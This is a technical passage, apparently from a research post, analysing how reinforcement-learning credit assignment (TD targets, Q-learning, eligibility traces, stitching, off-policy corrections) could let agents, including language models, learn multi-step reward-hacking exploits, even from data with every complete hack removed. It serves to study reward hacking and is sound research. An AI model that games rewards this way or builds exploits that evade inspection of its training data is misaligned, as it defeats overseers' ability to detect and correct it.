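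Bengio and colleagues trained networks on an expert's play in three Atari games and measured how an update at one state changed the loss at states up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the network learned from fixed targets, such as the returns the expert received, an update also improved predictions for states within about ten steps. With Q-learning, the improvement was more than ten times smaller and faded faster. In Ms. Pac-Man, gradients at neighbouring states became more similar as λ approached 1. They conclude that Q-learning leads networks to memorise their training data, much like a table.

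They suggest that unstable targets are part of the cause. If two similar states have TD errors of opposite signs, correcting one estimate makes the other worse, and training tends to make their representations less similar. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds weak interference in agents trained with TD methods. In networks trained with policy gradients, however, it finds that an update at one state strongly affects the policy at others.

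So preparation may be more likely to spread to new tasks through the policy than through a one-step critic. False credit from generalisation seems most likely when a critic learns from long returns, which help it generalise, and the policy gets its credit from that critic with a low λ. However, the Atari measurements compare nearby moments in one game, not matching moments in different tasks, and a large pretrained model may represent two tasks as similar before reinforcement learning begins. More generalisation isn't always better. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that a network needs some interference to extrapolate at all, but may extrapolate wrongly if it has a lot.

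### Leakage

Bootstrapping can also spread a local error to states that the critic would otherwise value correctly. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage and observed it near maze walls. In one of their mazes, a wall completely separates two rooms. Only the lower room contains a reward, so every position in the upper room is worth zero. The critic's input is a pair of coordinates, which are almost the same on either side of the wall, so the critic overestimates a narrow strip just above it. The error stays in that strip when the critic learns from full returns. TD spreads it far into the room, because positions from which the agent can move into the strip take on part of its value, and then so do the positions that lead to those.

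Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, calculate how far such an error travels along a row of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. From each state after 0, the agent moves away from 0 with probability u, which is below ½, and otherwise moves towards it. There are no rewards, so all true values are zero, but the critic is stuck with an estimate of ε at state 0. TD stops changing the other estimates when

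V(s) = γ[u V(s+1) + (1 − u) V(s−1)]

The only solution that doesn't grow without limit is

V(s) = ε rˢ, with r = [1 − √(1 − 4u(1 − u)γ²)] / (2uγ)

With u = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, about 5% of the error remains ten steps away. With γ = 0.99, 64% remains. As γ approaches 1, the whole error spreads along the row.

Suppose the critic in the ten-decision task can distinguish A from B at decisions 2 to 9 but not at decision 10, where it overvalues the prepared state in B by 0.7. Because the task has no discount, one-step targets pass the full 0.7 back to every earlier prepared state. Training the earlier estimates on full returns would confine the error to decision 10.

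Exploits may be especially prone to leakage, because one small detail, such as a missing permission, can separate a state where the exploit works from one where it doesn't. Sharp differences in value also cause errors in simulated robot tasks. In *One for All* (2026), a fully trained model's typical TD error stayed around 10 in a task with values around 100, and the paper attributes this to large jumps in the value function.

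In the 2018 maze experiments, the leakage disappeared when the critic received a hand-designed input that separated the two sides of a wall. Representations learned from the order in which states occurred helped less. Longer targets also help, and *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) calculates that targets spanning h steps can reduce accumulated error by up to a factor of h. Even with leakage, TD can be the better choice when there are few episodes, because it has lower variance.

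### Overestimation

Q-learning has an additional upward bias. Its target uses the highest of several estimates, and the highest is likely to be one with a positive error. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that this can happen whatever causes the errors. If m actions in a state are all worth V, the errors in their estimates sum to zero and the mean squared error is C, then

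maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

If the errors for two actions are +0.1 and −0.1, the target is 0.1 too high, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states.

Overestimated values change the agent's choices only if some are overestimated more than others. Estimates are usually less accurate in states with little data, and a rare preparatory action leads to such states. Suppose the ten-decision task has no exploit and each routine decision offers two equivalent actions, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors on the prepared path have a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher of the two estimates is too high by 0.056 on average, which adds up to 0.45 over eight decisions. The agent takes the unprepared path 19 times as often, so if errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, the excess there is only 0.10. The difference of 0.35 is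 more than the 0.2 lost by preparing, so Q-learning would tend to rate preparing above not preparing, even though the exploit doesn't exist, at least until more visits reduced the errors.

Sarsa's target doesn't select the highest estimate, so Sarsa avoids this bias as long as the policy doesn't follow the same noisy estimates. In a simulation in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), Q-learning with noisy targets learned faster than Sarsa but settled above the true optimal values. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proves, under some basic assumptions, that actor-critic methods also overestimate values when the policy is trained to maximise its critic's estimates.

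Overestimation is common in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed six Atari games in which DQN's estimates ended up well above the returns the agent earned. In two extreme cases, scores fell when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the best action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. Ten years later, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their own method, which trains two sets of estimates that evaluate each other's choices, reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Fully separate networks lowered the estimates further, often below the true values, but those agents performed slightly worse than agents whose two sets shared layers. These measurements average over all the states an agent visited, so they don't show how large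 the bias is in rare states that lead to an exploit.

### What experiments have not yet measured

The credits in the ten-decision task are derived, but experiments have shown leakage, overestimation and the weak generalisation of TD critics. No published study seems to have measured the value a critic assigns to states from which an exploit is available but unused, or tested whether that value carries over to tasks where the agent never used an exploit.

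*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closest. In one of its seven environments, a simulated robot arm should reach a target, but it gets a bonus of 50 if its tip stays in a small region for 15 frames in a row. The first 14 frames earn none of the bonus, so they are somewhat like preparation. An actor-critic agent consistently discovered the exploit once a target happened to lie inside the region, which gave the agent a legitimate reason to hold still there.

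Their safeguard trains two copies of the agent, one with a new experience and one without, and rejects the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower on the agent's current estimates. A version that looked only one training step ahead did not reliably prevent hacking. Opryshko and colleagues explain that the policy changes only once the critic values the new behaviour more highly, and by then its estimates already favour the hack. Their explanation fits the account of credit given here, but they report the agents' returns during those 14 frames, not the critic's estimates.

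Existing methods allow a direct test. *TPPO* checks its critics by sampling many continuations from selected points in a response and comparing the results with the critics' estimates. Researchers could run the same check at prepared states, both in tasks where the agent has used an exploit and in similar tasks where it has not.

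## Can an agent learn an exploit plan that no single episode contained?

Some algorithms can learn such a plan by stitching, which *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as combining parts of different episodes into new ones that the data did not contain. If one episode contains the preparation and another contains the exploit, an algorithm that stitches can estimate the value of doing one after the other before the agent has done both in a single episode.

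### Preparation and exploit in separate episodes

Suppose an algorithm learns from a fixed set of 200 episodes of the ten-decision task. In 180 of them, the agent doesn't prepare and finishes honestly. In ten, it prepares and then finishes honestly, for a total reward of 0.8. The remaining ten are exploit fragments. They start at decision 2 with the preparation already in place, perhaps because an earlier user left the system that way, and end in the exploit for a reward of 2.

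Regression on full returns values the preparation by averaging the returns that followed it. Every episode that included the preparation ended with an honest finish, so preparing gets a value of 0.8, against 1.0 for not preparing. More data of the same kind would not change this.

Q-learning uses the exploit's reward of 2 as the value of the prepared state at decision 10. The preparing episodes pass through the same states as the fragments, so repeated updates carry this value back to decision 2. Preparing is then worth −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, and an agent that follows these estimates would carry out the whole plan on its first attempt.

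On-policy TD learning, such as Sarsa, gives a value in between. At decision 10, the agent exploited in half of the prepared episodes and finished honestly in the other half, so the prepared states are worth 1.5 and preparing is worth 1.3. In general, if the exploit follows a fraction f of visits to the prepared states, preparing is worth 0.8 + f.

| Share of prepared visits that exploit (f) | Full returns | On-policy TD | Q-learning |
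|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The value 1.3 is correct for preparing under a policy that copies the average behaviour of the pooled data in each state. That policy would exploit in half of its prepared episodes, although none of the policies that collected the data ever prepared and then exploited. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) uses such a policy to define stitching. The policy visits each state as often overall as the original policies did, but from a given state it can reach futures that none of them reached.

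### What the maximum adds to bootstrapping

Ghugare and colleagues distinguish several abilities that researchers often call stitching. Sarsa and Q-learning can both connect states that never occurred in the same episode. Only Q-learning can evaluate a policy other than the one that collected the data, and improve on it repeatedly. In the example with f at 50%, connecting the fragments raises the value of preparing from 0.8 to 1.3, and taking the maximum over actions raises it from 1.3 to 1.8.

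The maximum matters most when the exploit is rare. When f is 1%, connecting the fragments adds only 0.01 to the value of preparing, and the maximum adds the rest.

Longer targets undo some of the stitching, because they contain more of what happened in the episode itself. With an eligibility trace, on-policy TD values preparing at

0.8 + f(1 − λ⁹)

With f at 50%, this is 1.3 at λ = 0, about 1.11 at λ = 0.9 and 0.8 at λ = 1. Preparing appears better than not preparing only if λ is below about 0.945. A high λ helped when one episode contained the whole plan, but here it makes the estimated value of preparing depend more on the honest finish that followed.

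Q-learning with n-step returns loses the benefit of the maximum in a similar way. With 5-step targets and no correction for off-policy data, the estimate at decision 6 is the average return from there onwards, including honest finishes, so preparing is valued at 1.3 instead of 1.8. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, give an example on a 4 × 4 grid where the data contain two poor paths and the best path joins a piece of each. Three-step targets give a good first move a low value because the recorded path ran into a penalty soon afterwards. Their method learns the return between pairs of states for many distances, then picks the distance and intermediate state with the highest estimated return.

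### Stitching through the policy

An agent that keeps collecting new episodes can also combine the fragments without a critic. From the exploit fragments, it learns to exploit in the prepared state. The next time it happens to prepare, it is likely to exploit as well, and the full return then credits both actions.

The earlier policy-gradient calculation started with preparation at 5%, exploitation at 10% and a step size of 0.1. If a tenth of all training episodes start in the prepared state at decision 2, the agent visits prepared states about three times as often. It reaches the threshold of exploiting in 20% of prepared episodes after about 240 updates instead of 860, and preparation falls to about 4.5% instead of 3.5% before it recovers.

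So the strict contrast between 0.8 and 1.8 applies only to fixed datasets. During live training, a full-return method can learn the plan once an episode contains both steps. If the agent prepares with probability p and exploits with probability q once prepared, the first preparation takes 1/p episodes on average and the first complete plan takes 1/(pq). Stitching in the critic can avoid the longer wait, which is ten times the shorter one at the starting policy's q of 0.1. It can't help an agent that never prepares, unless the critic generalises from another action.

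### Supervised methods that fail to connect the pieces

Ghugare and colleagues tested methods that treat reinforcement learning as imitation. These methods learn which actions preceded a given outcome, such as reaching a certain place or earning a certain total reward, and at test time the user asks for an outcome. In the ten-decision task, no episode earned a total of 1.8, so a model asked for that total would have nothing to imitate.

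Ghugare and colleagues give an example with five states, in which one policy goes from state 2 to state 3 and another from state 3 to state 4, but neither ever goes from 2 to 4. Even an infinite dataset from these two policies contains no episode that starts in 2 and ends in 4. Dynamic programming can pass the value of 4 back through 3 to 2. An imitation method has to generalise to a start and goal that never occur together in the data, which they call combinatorial generalisation.

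They first found that a popular set of maze benchmarks hardly tested this, because most of the test pairs occurred together in the training data. They then built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed within its own region of the maze, and tested routes between regions. Two imitation methods, Decision Transformer and RvS, performed poorly. Neither a tenfold increase in data, to 10 million transitions, nor more layers helped Decision Transformer much.

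One of the tests comes closer to an exploit because the goal is a total reward rather than a place. The agent sees a room with two keys, each worth 1, and should collect both and return to the start. Two policies collected the data, one always fetching the first key and the other always fetching the second, so no episode earned a total of 2.

Their remedy changes the training data but not the learning method. It finds a state in another episode that resembles the original goal, then replaces that goal with a later state from the other episode. This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks and on all four image-based ones, including the task with the keys. The main experiments compare imitation methods with and without this change, so they are stronger evidence that imitation lacks stitching than that TD learning provides it.

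### Monte Carlo critics can stitch too

Bortkiewicz and colleagues test TD learning directly. Their agents pick up boxes on a small grid and carry them to target squares. The grid has no walls and no irreversible moves, and the experimenters control exactly which combinations of start and goal occur in training. The agents act on their critics' estimates without a separate policy network, so the results concern the critics alone.

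In one experiment, the agent learns to move boxes from one quarter of a 6 × 6 board to a neighbouring quarter, and is then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. It can do this by combining two kinds of move it learned in training, with the first ending in a state it has already seen and the second starting there. The preparation and the exploit connect in the same way in the ten-decision task. With one box, DQN with TD targets was almost perfect in both training and testing, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test. With more boxes, DQN's success also fell, to 0% with four.

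This is partly because the agent doesn't always take the familiar route. If it carries one box to the final quarter while the others are still on their way, it creates an arrangement that never occurred in training, where the critic's estimates are unreliable. The ten-decision task doesn't have this problem, because the preparing episodes cover every state between the preparation and the exploit. A real plan with many routine steps might well pass through states that training didn't cover.

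In a second design, training episodes start with some boxes already on their targets, and test episodes start with none. No single intermediate state connects a training episode from the test's starting position with one that reaches the test's goal, so the critic has to generalise. The agent can solve the test without leaving states it knows. After training that required moving two of three boxes, most methods did nearly as well on the test as in training, whether they used TD or Monte Carlo targets. Only the Monte Carlo version of DQN did not, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute mainly to poor exploration. Contrastive RL, a Monte Carlo method that learns which states tend to follow which, still did well on four boxes after moving only three in training.

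A larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that critic size matters more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. But they tested size only in this second design. TD had a clear lead where fragments met in an exact shared state, and it is unknown whether a larger Monte Carlo critic would match it there.

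Other results on network size are mixed. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained with contrastive RL on goals at most 3 units away, then had to cross a U-shaped maze spanning 6 units. With 4-layer networks it reached only the easiest test goal, while with 64-layer networks it sometimes reached the hardest. But extra depth did not improve the TD methods in the same study, and there was little sign that it helped contrastive RL on fixed datasets. Park and colleagues likewise found that larger networks were not enough on the long robot tasks described earlier.

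The difference between live and fixed data may explain some of this. *1000 Layer Networks* reports an experiment in which a deep and a shallow network learned from the same stream of experience, collected by a third network. The deep network did better when the collector explored well, but both did poorly when it explored badly. Size therefore seems to help a critic combine experience that covers the right states, but not to make up for missing experience. That gives little reason to expect a large critic to discover an exploit plan from data that rarely include the prepared states.

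### Joining long segments

One-step TD has to carry the exploit's value through every decision between the fragments and the preparation, and errors can accumulate on the way. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, join whole segments instead. Their method applies to tasks where the agent should reach a goal g from a state s in as few steps as possible and chance plays no part. If the shortest route takes d(s, g) steps, then a detour through any waypoint w can't be shorter:

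d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

With the value of a goal defined as V(s, g) = γ^d(s, g), the sum of distances becomes a product of values, which gives the update

V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) V(w, g)

Known single steps have the value γ. Joining two single steps makes a segment of two, joining two of those makes a segment of four, and so on. In the best case, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the distance. Joining the ten actions from the start of the ten-decision task to the completed exploit would take four rounds, and joining 4,000 actions would take twelve.

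Taking the maximum over all possible waypoints caused severe overestimation in practice, for the same reason that Q-learning overestimates. Transitive RL therefore considers only waypoints from the same episode and replaces the strict maximum with a softer one, which penalises low estimates more than high ones. Suppose low estimates had a weight of 0.7 and high ones 0.3, and the penalty were applied to the values of the actions at decision 10, with half of the prepared visits ending in the exploit. The prepared state would then be worth 1.7 and preparing 1.5. Preparing would be worth 1.3 with the average and 1.8 with the true maximum.

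Park, Oberai and colleagues compared the update rules on fixed datasets of a billion transitions.

| Average success rate | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13% | 37% | 51% |

TD with n-step targets could match Transitive RL only when the best n was chosen separately for each task. These experiments tested long horizons but did not deliberately keep starts and goals in separate episodes, so they are indirect evidence about stitching.

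Transitive RL only uses waypoints from the same episode, so it can miss an exploit plan that no single episode contained. In the example with 200 episodes, the unprepared start and the completed exploit never occur together, so Transitive RL would never train the value of reaching one from the other. It can improve a segment with a faster version from another episode, but only between states that some episode connects. *GTRL* (2026) identifies this gap and fills it by adding a one-step TD target, which exists for every pair of state and goal. It also points out that the original update converges to the value of the luckiest route in the data, so an exploit that worked once by chance could look reliable. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) instead changes the order of learning by splitting each segment at its midpoint and training the short pieces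 before the long ones.

### From reaching goals to exploiting rewards

If Q-learning can join two fragments of a route through a maze, the same updates can join a preparation from one episode to an exploit from another. An agent could then still learn the plan from a dataset after every episode containing a complete hack had been removed, and someone who read all the remaining episodes would find no example of it.

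Goal-reaching tests are probably easier than learning such an exploit plan in two ways. Their training methods usually relabel episodes afterward so that any state the agent reached can serve as a goal, and the critic learns about many pairs of states from every episode. A reward exploit gives its extra reward in only one place. The agent in a goal-reaching test is also told which goal to reach, but an agent has to find an exploit without being told what it is.

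As with the pooled visitors in the web-shop example, stitching goes wrong when the critic can't detect a difference that matters. The exploit would fail if its fragments began with full access to a system and the preparation obtains only partial access, but Q-learning could still value preparing at 1.8.

There seems to be no published test of whether an agent can stitch together a reward exploit from parts of separate episodes. All the experiments above reward behaviour that the designers wanted, and none removes complete exploits from the data to see whether an agent reconstructs them.

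### Fragments in language-model training

There are a few comparisons in language models, again with correct rewards. In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) trained small GPT-2 models on fixed datasets of text games and dialogues that contained many poor episodes. They compared a critic trained on full returns with a form of Q-learning, and scaled the scores so that 50 is the average return in the data and 100 is the maximum. Q-learning scored 99.9 in a fully visible maze, against 75.0 for full returns, and 91.8 against 71.9 in a text-based navigation game. Full returns did better in the dialogue tasks, for example scoring 88.0 against 75.0 when the model had to guess a city by asking questions. Q-learning here differs from full returns in both bootstrapping and the softened maximum, so the scores don't separate the effects of the two. They do suggest that Q-learning's large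 advantage in simple games can disappear when the language is complex.

More recent work trains models without a critic, so any combination of skills has to happen in the policy. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models either on single operations, such as inserting one item into a data structure, or on whole sequences of operations. Both groups received a reward only for a correct final answer and trained for the same number of steps. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. Models trained on single operations often got better at those operations but not reliably at sequences, and when insertions and deletions alternated, they did little better than before training. He and colleagues suggest this is because errors compound along a sequence and because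 the middle of a sequence contains states that isolated exercises don't cover. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap between isolated and combined mathematical skills.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found more flexible combination in models that had already learned a set of text transformations. The models learned to combine these when reinforcement learning used simple combinations, but not when it used only single transformations. The ability extended to longer combinations and to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on combined problems achieved nothing unless earlier supervised training had included some examples of combination, and notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

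In all these tasks the prompt states which operations to combine, but an agent would have to discover for itself that a preparation makes an exploit possible. Practising the two separately is therefore probably not enough for a model trained without a critic. Given the transfer that Yuan and colleagues observed, however, a model that has learned simple two-step hacks in some tasks might build new ones in other tasks from steps it already knows.

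## What happens to the credit when the data come from a different policy?

An eligibility trace credits an action for the rewards that followed it, including rewards from steps the agent would no longer take. In the stitching example, long targets included the rewards from honest finishes, which lowered the estimated value of preparing. The same mismatch with the current policy arises whenever an algorithm learns from stored data, exploratory actions or episodes played by an older version of the agent. Off-policy corrections address this by reweighting or shortening the trace, which also determines which late rewards can reach an early preparation directly.

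### Importance ratios

The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, μ, and the policy whose values the algorithm estimates is the target policy, π. An action's importance ratio is

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

If the target policy takes an action twice as often as the behaviour policy did, the action counts double. Over a sequence of actions, these ratios multiply. The weighted average is correct for the target policy, provided the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy would take.

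This weighting increases the variance of the estimates. In the ten-decision task, when the policy being evaluated always exploits, each exploiting episode has a weight of ten and gives an estimate of −0.2 + 10 × 2 = 19.8 for preparing. Episodes that prepare but finish honestly give −0.2. The average is the correct 1.8, but the standard deviation is 6, compared with 0.3 for ordinary full returns under the starting policy.

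Longer sequences are much worse, even when the routine choices don't affect the reward. If each of the eight routine decisions offers two equivalent actions, and the starting policy picks evenly between them while the target policy always picks the same one, then only one prepared episode in 2,560 has any weight beyond decision 1, and its weight is 2,560.

### The product starts one step later

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, write the main corrections as one update with different coefficients c:

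Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [δₜ + γcₜ₊₁δₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₁cₜ₊₂δₜ₊₂ + …]

δₜ = rₜ + γ Σₐ π(a|sₜ₊₁) Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

| Method | Coefficient c of a later action |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ |
| Tree Backup | λπ |
| Retrace | λ min(1, π/μ) |
| Watkins's Q(λ) | λ if the action is greedy, otherwise 0 |

The product begins at step t + 1 and omits the coefficient of aₜ, because Q(sₜ, aₜ) already assumes that the agent takes aₜ, however unlikely that action was. For a TD error at a later step, the product does include the coefficient of the action taken at that step.

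Munos and colleagues prove that, with a discount below 1, the expected update converges to the target policy's values if every coefficient lies between 0 and π/μ. Tree Backup meets this condition but shortens traces even when the two policies are identical. With two equally likely actions at each routine decision, Tree Backup at λ = 1 halves the trace eight times and then multiplies it by the 10% probability of exploiting. The exploit's TD error therefore reaches the preparation with a weight of 1/2,560. Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced, leaves this weight at 1.

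The difference disappears when the target policy is greedy, as in Q-learning, because the policy then takes the greedy action with probability 1 and every other action with probability 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *TBQ(σ)*, point out that Tree Backup and Retrace both become identical to Watkins's Q(λ) in this case.

### The exploit has to become greedy first

This example uses Watkins's Q(λ) in the original ten-decision task, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The estimate for finishing honestly after preparation is close to 1, and the estimate for exploiting starts at 0. Each routine decision has only one action, so that action is always greedy.

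The first exploit raises its estimate to 0.2. The honest finish is still the greedy action, so the exploit's coefficient is 0 and credit for the reward of 2 goes no further back than decision 10. After seven exploits, which take about 1,400 episodes at the starting policy's rate, the estimate is 1.04 and the exploit is the greedy action. From then on its coefficient is 1, and a single pass carries its TD error back to decision 1.

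The preparation is also exploratory at this point, since it still looks like a loss of 0.2. This doesn't affect its own credit, because the product doesn't include its coefficient. It would affect only the credit for earlier actions.

As in one-step Q-learning, episodes in which the agent prepares but finishes honestly can now also pass the exploit's value back to preparing. The algorithm cuts the trace at the honest finish, so the target for preparing becomes −0.2 plus the current estimate of the exploit's value. This target exceeds 1.0, the value of not preparing, after the ninth exploit.

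In a longer plan, the trace can be cut at more points. Suppose the exploit also requires a second preparation at decision 5, which reduces the reward by another 0.2, and the exploit's estimate has already settled near 2. The second preparation can receive the exploit's value directly. But as long as the agent values this preparation less than skipping it, its coefficient is 0, and nothing that happens from decision 5 onwards reaches decision 1 through the trace.

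The remaining credit has to arrive by bootstrapping. Three passes raise the estimate for the second preparation from 0.8 to 1.07, above the 1.0 for skipping it. The maximum at decision 5 then includes the value of the second preparation, and the trace can carry this value to decision 1. Each additional exploratory step between the first preparation and the exploit adds another wait for bootstrapping to raise an estimate.

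Exploratory actions that don't matter also cut the trace. If each routine decision offers two equivalent actions and the agent takes the non-greedy one 10% of the time, the trace survives eight decisions in 43% of episodes and eighty decisions in about one episode in 4,600.

### V-trace and the preparation's own ratio

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, describe a system in which many copies of the agent collect experience while a central learner updates the policy. The copies lag a few updates behind. To correct for this, the learner uses V-trace, which estimates the values of states:

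v(sₜ) = V(sₜ) + δₜ + γcₜδₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜcₜ₊₁δₜ₊₂ + …

δₜ = min(ρ̄, ρₜ) [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)], cₜ = min(c̄, ρₜ)

This product starts with the action taken in the valued state, because V(s) doesn't assume any particular action. The policy update also multiplies an action's score by that action's own truncated ratio. If the agent prepared in 5% of episodes when the data were collected and now prepares in 3.5%, the preparation gets 0.7 times the credit it would otherwise receive.

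Espeholt and colleagues show that the limit c̄ affects only how fast the estimates converge, while the limit ρ̄ changes what they converge to. When the estimates are stored in a table, they converge to the values of a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π). This policy lies between the behaviour policy μ and the target policy π.

Truncating the importance ratios can hide the fact that preparing has become worthwhile. Suppose the copies exploit in a tenth of prepared episodes and the learner would now exploit in half. Preparing is then worth 1.3 to the learner, and not preparing is worth 1.0. With ρ̄ = 1, the weights at decision 10 are 0.1 for the exploit and 0.5 for the honest finish, so V-trace computes the value as if the agent exploits one time in six. This makes preparing appear to be worth only 0.97. Any limit above 1.25 would make preparing correctly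 appear better, and a limit of 5 would remove the bias, but higher limits increase variance. Fresh data would also remove the bias.

### Keeping the trace after an exploratory step

Daley, White and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, object that rules such as Retrace set each trace coefficient from a single action. These coefficients never exceed 1, so a trace that has shrunk can't grow back, even if later actions are much more likely under the target policy than under the policy that collected the data.

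Their example is a tightrope, a row of states in which the agent must choose the correct action every time to earn a reward. The behaviour policy chooses at random between two actions. Suppose there are ten steps, and the target policy chooses the correct action with 90% probability at every step except one. At that step, which comes somewhere after the first, it chooses the wrong action with 90% probability. In a successful episode, exact importance sampling gives the first action a weight of 22, but Retrace at λ = 1 gives it only 0.2.

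A trajectory-aware trace depends on the whole sequence so far. The simplest kind multiplies all the ratios and caps the product at 1, but Daley and colleagues found a problem in which this diverges. Their method, Recency-Bounded Importance Sampling, sets the new trace to the smaller of λᵗ and the previous trace times the current ratio. They prove that a method converges to the target policy's values if its trace never exceeds the previous trace times the current ratio.

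In the task with two preparations, suppose the target policy takes the second preparation a fifth as often as the behaviour policy does, but exploits nine times as often. At λ = 1, Retrace gives the first preparation 0.2 of the exploit's TD error. The trajectory-aware trace falls to 0.2 at the second preparation (decision 5) but returns to 1 at the exploit (decision 10). If the target policy is greedy, the trace can't recover after an exploratory action, because that action's ratio is 0 and no later ratio can restore a trace that has reached 0.

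Peng's Q(λ), published in 1996, never cuts the trace. Its first TD error is the same as in Q-learning, and each later one compares the outcome with the highest estimate in the state. At λ = 0.9, credit from the first exploit in the ten-decision task therefore reaches the preparation at once, with a weight of λ⁹, or 0.39. The disadvantage is that credit from honest finishes also travels back after the exploit has become the greedy choice. The estimates settle at the values of a policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and acts greedily otherwise.

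*Gated Q-learning* (Daley, 2026) adds a gate χ, between 0 and 1, that sets how far the method lies between the other two. The trace is multiplied by λ after a greedy action, as usual, and by λχ after an exploratory one. Setting χ to 0 gives Watkins's method, and setting it to 1 gives Peng's. The table shows the effect in the original task for an agent that keeps following the starting policy, with λ = 0.9.

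| Gate χ | Weight of the exploit's TD error at decision 1 before the exploit is greedy | Long-run estimate for preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Watkins) | 0 | 1.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 1.44 |
| 1 (Peng) | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Peng's method gives the preparation credit earliest but ends up assigning it a lower value than not preparing. A λ below about 0.89 would reverse that ranking. Behaviour that becomes greedier during training would also reverse it, because the bias comes from the honest finishes the agent still chooses. The intermediate gate passes some credit immediately and keeps the correct ranking.

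Daley tested 9,261 combinations of step size, λ and gate on a row of 19 states. The agent moved left or right at random and had to learn the values of the best policy. The best combination had a gate of χ = 0.45 and λ = 1, and gates between 0.2 and 0.6 all worked well. The best λ was 0.7 for Peng's method and 0.95 for Watkins's. Daley limited each run to 500 steps to measure early learning. A longer test would favour Watkins's method, which has no lasting bias.

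### Extending a target only through good actions

Many robot-control agents use models that produce actions but not their probabilities, so an algorithm can't compute ratios for them. The method of Xu and colleagues, which avoided the growth of error on the combination lock, compares values instead. It samples N candidate actions from a model of the behaviour policy. If the critic's value for the recorded action is at least as high as its value for the best candidate, the target continues through the recorded action. Otherwise the target stops there and uses the critic's estimate.

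The comparison is meant to limit the bias that poor recorded actions add to long targets. An n-step target differs from the true value by the sum of the advantages of the later actions it includes. Under a policy that always exploits, finishing honestly after preparing has an advantage of −1. The starting policy finishes honestly in nine of ten prepared episodes, which lowers the average full return for preparing from 1.8 to 0.9.

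For a task of H steps, Xu and colleagues combine this bias with the accumulation of small errors in one formula for the squared error at the start:

(error)² ≈ (H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² Ā²

Here L is the average squared TD error and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions in the targets. Over 1,000 steps, with an L of 0.01 and recorded actions that lose only 0.01 each on average, moving from one-step to ten-step targets reduces the accumulated error from about 3.2 to 1 but adds a bias of 9. If the recorded actions lost nothing, the ten-step targets would be better.

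They tested this on combination locks by replacing some of the recorded actions with wrong ones. The 64-step targets became inaccurate as soon as the data contained any wrong actions. The wrong actions didn't affect the one-step targets, but the gated method had a lower error than either at every length.

On six groups of simulated robot tasks, the gated method succeeded 74% of the time on average, against 49% for uncorrected 8-step targets. An otherwise identical version without the gate did worst. With the gate, 77% of targets remained one-step, 17% extended to two steps, and none extended beyond six of the sixteen steps available. Choosing which targets to extend therefore explains the improvement better than their length does. Most credit still moved back by bootstrapping, so it would take many updates to reach an early preparatory action.

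The gate also depends on the critic's ranking, a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In the ten-decision task, it would stop the exploit's reward at decision 10 until the critic rated the exploit at least as highly as the honest finish, much as Watkins's method does. It can also cut the trace at decisions that don't matter. If the recorded action and the N candidates are equally good and the critic's errors are random, the critic ranks the recorded action first with probability 1/(N + 1), or 20% with four candidates.

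### Stale samples in language-model training

Language models usually learn from slightly old data too. Generating responses in large batches is efficient, so training systems often split one batch across several updates, and the policy changes with each update. GRPO, a common critic-free method, scores each response against others to the same prompt. It corrects for the policy change with a separate importance ratio for each token.

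For an early token to receive correct credit from a stale response's reward, the weight must include the ratios of all later tokens, just as the product for Q(sₜ, aₜ) starts at step t + 1. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual objective leaves these ratios out by setting their product to 1.

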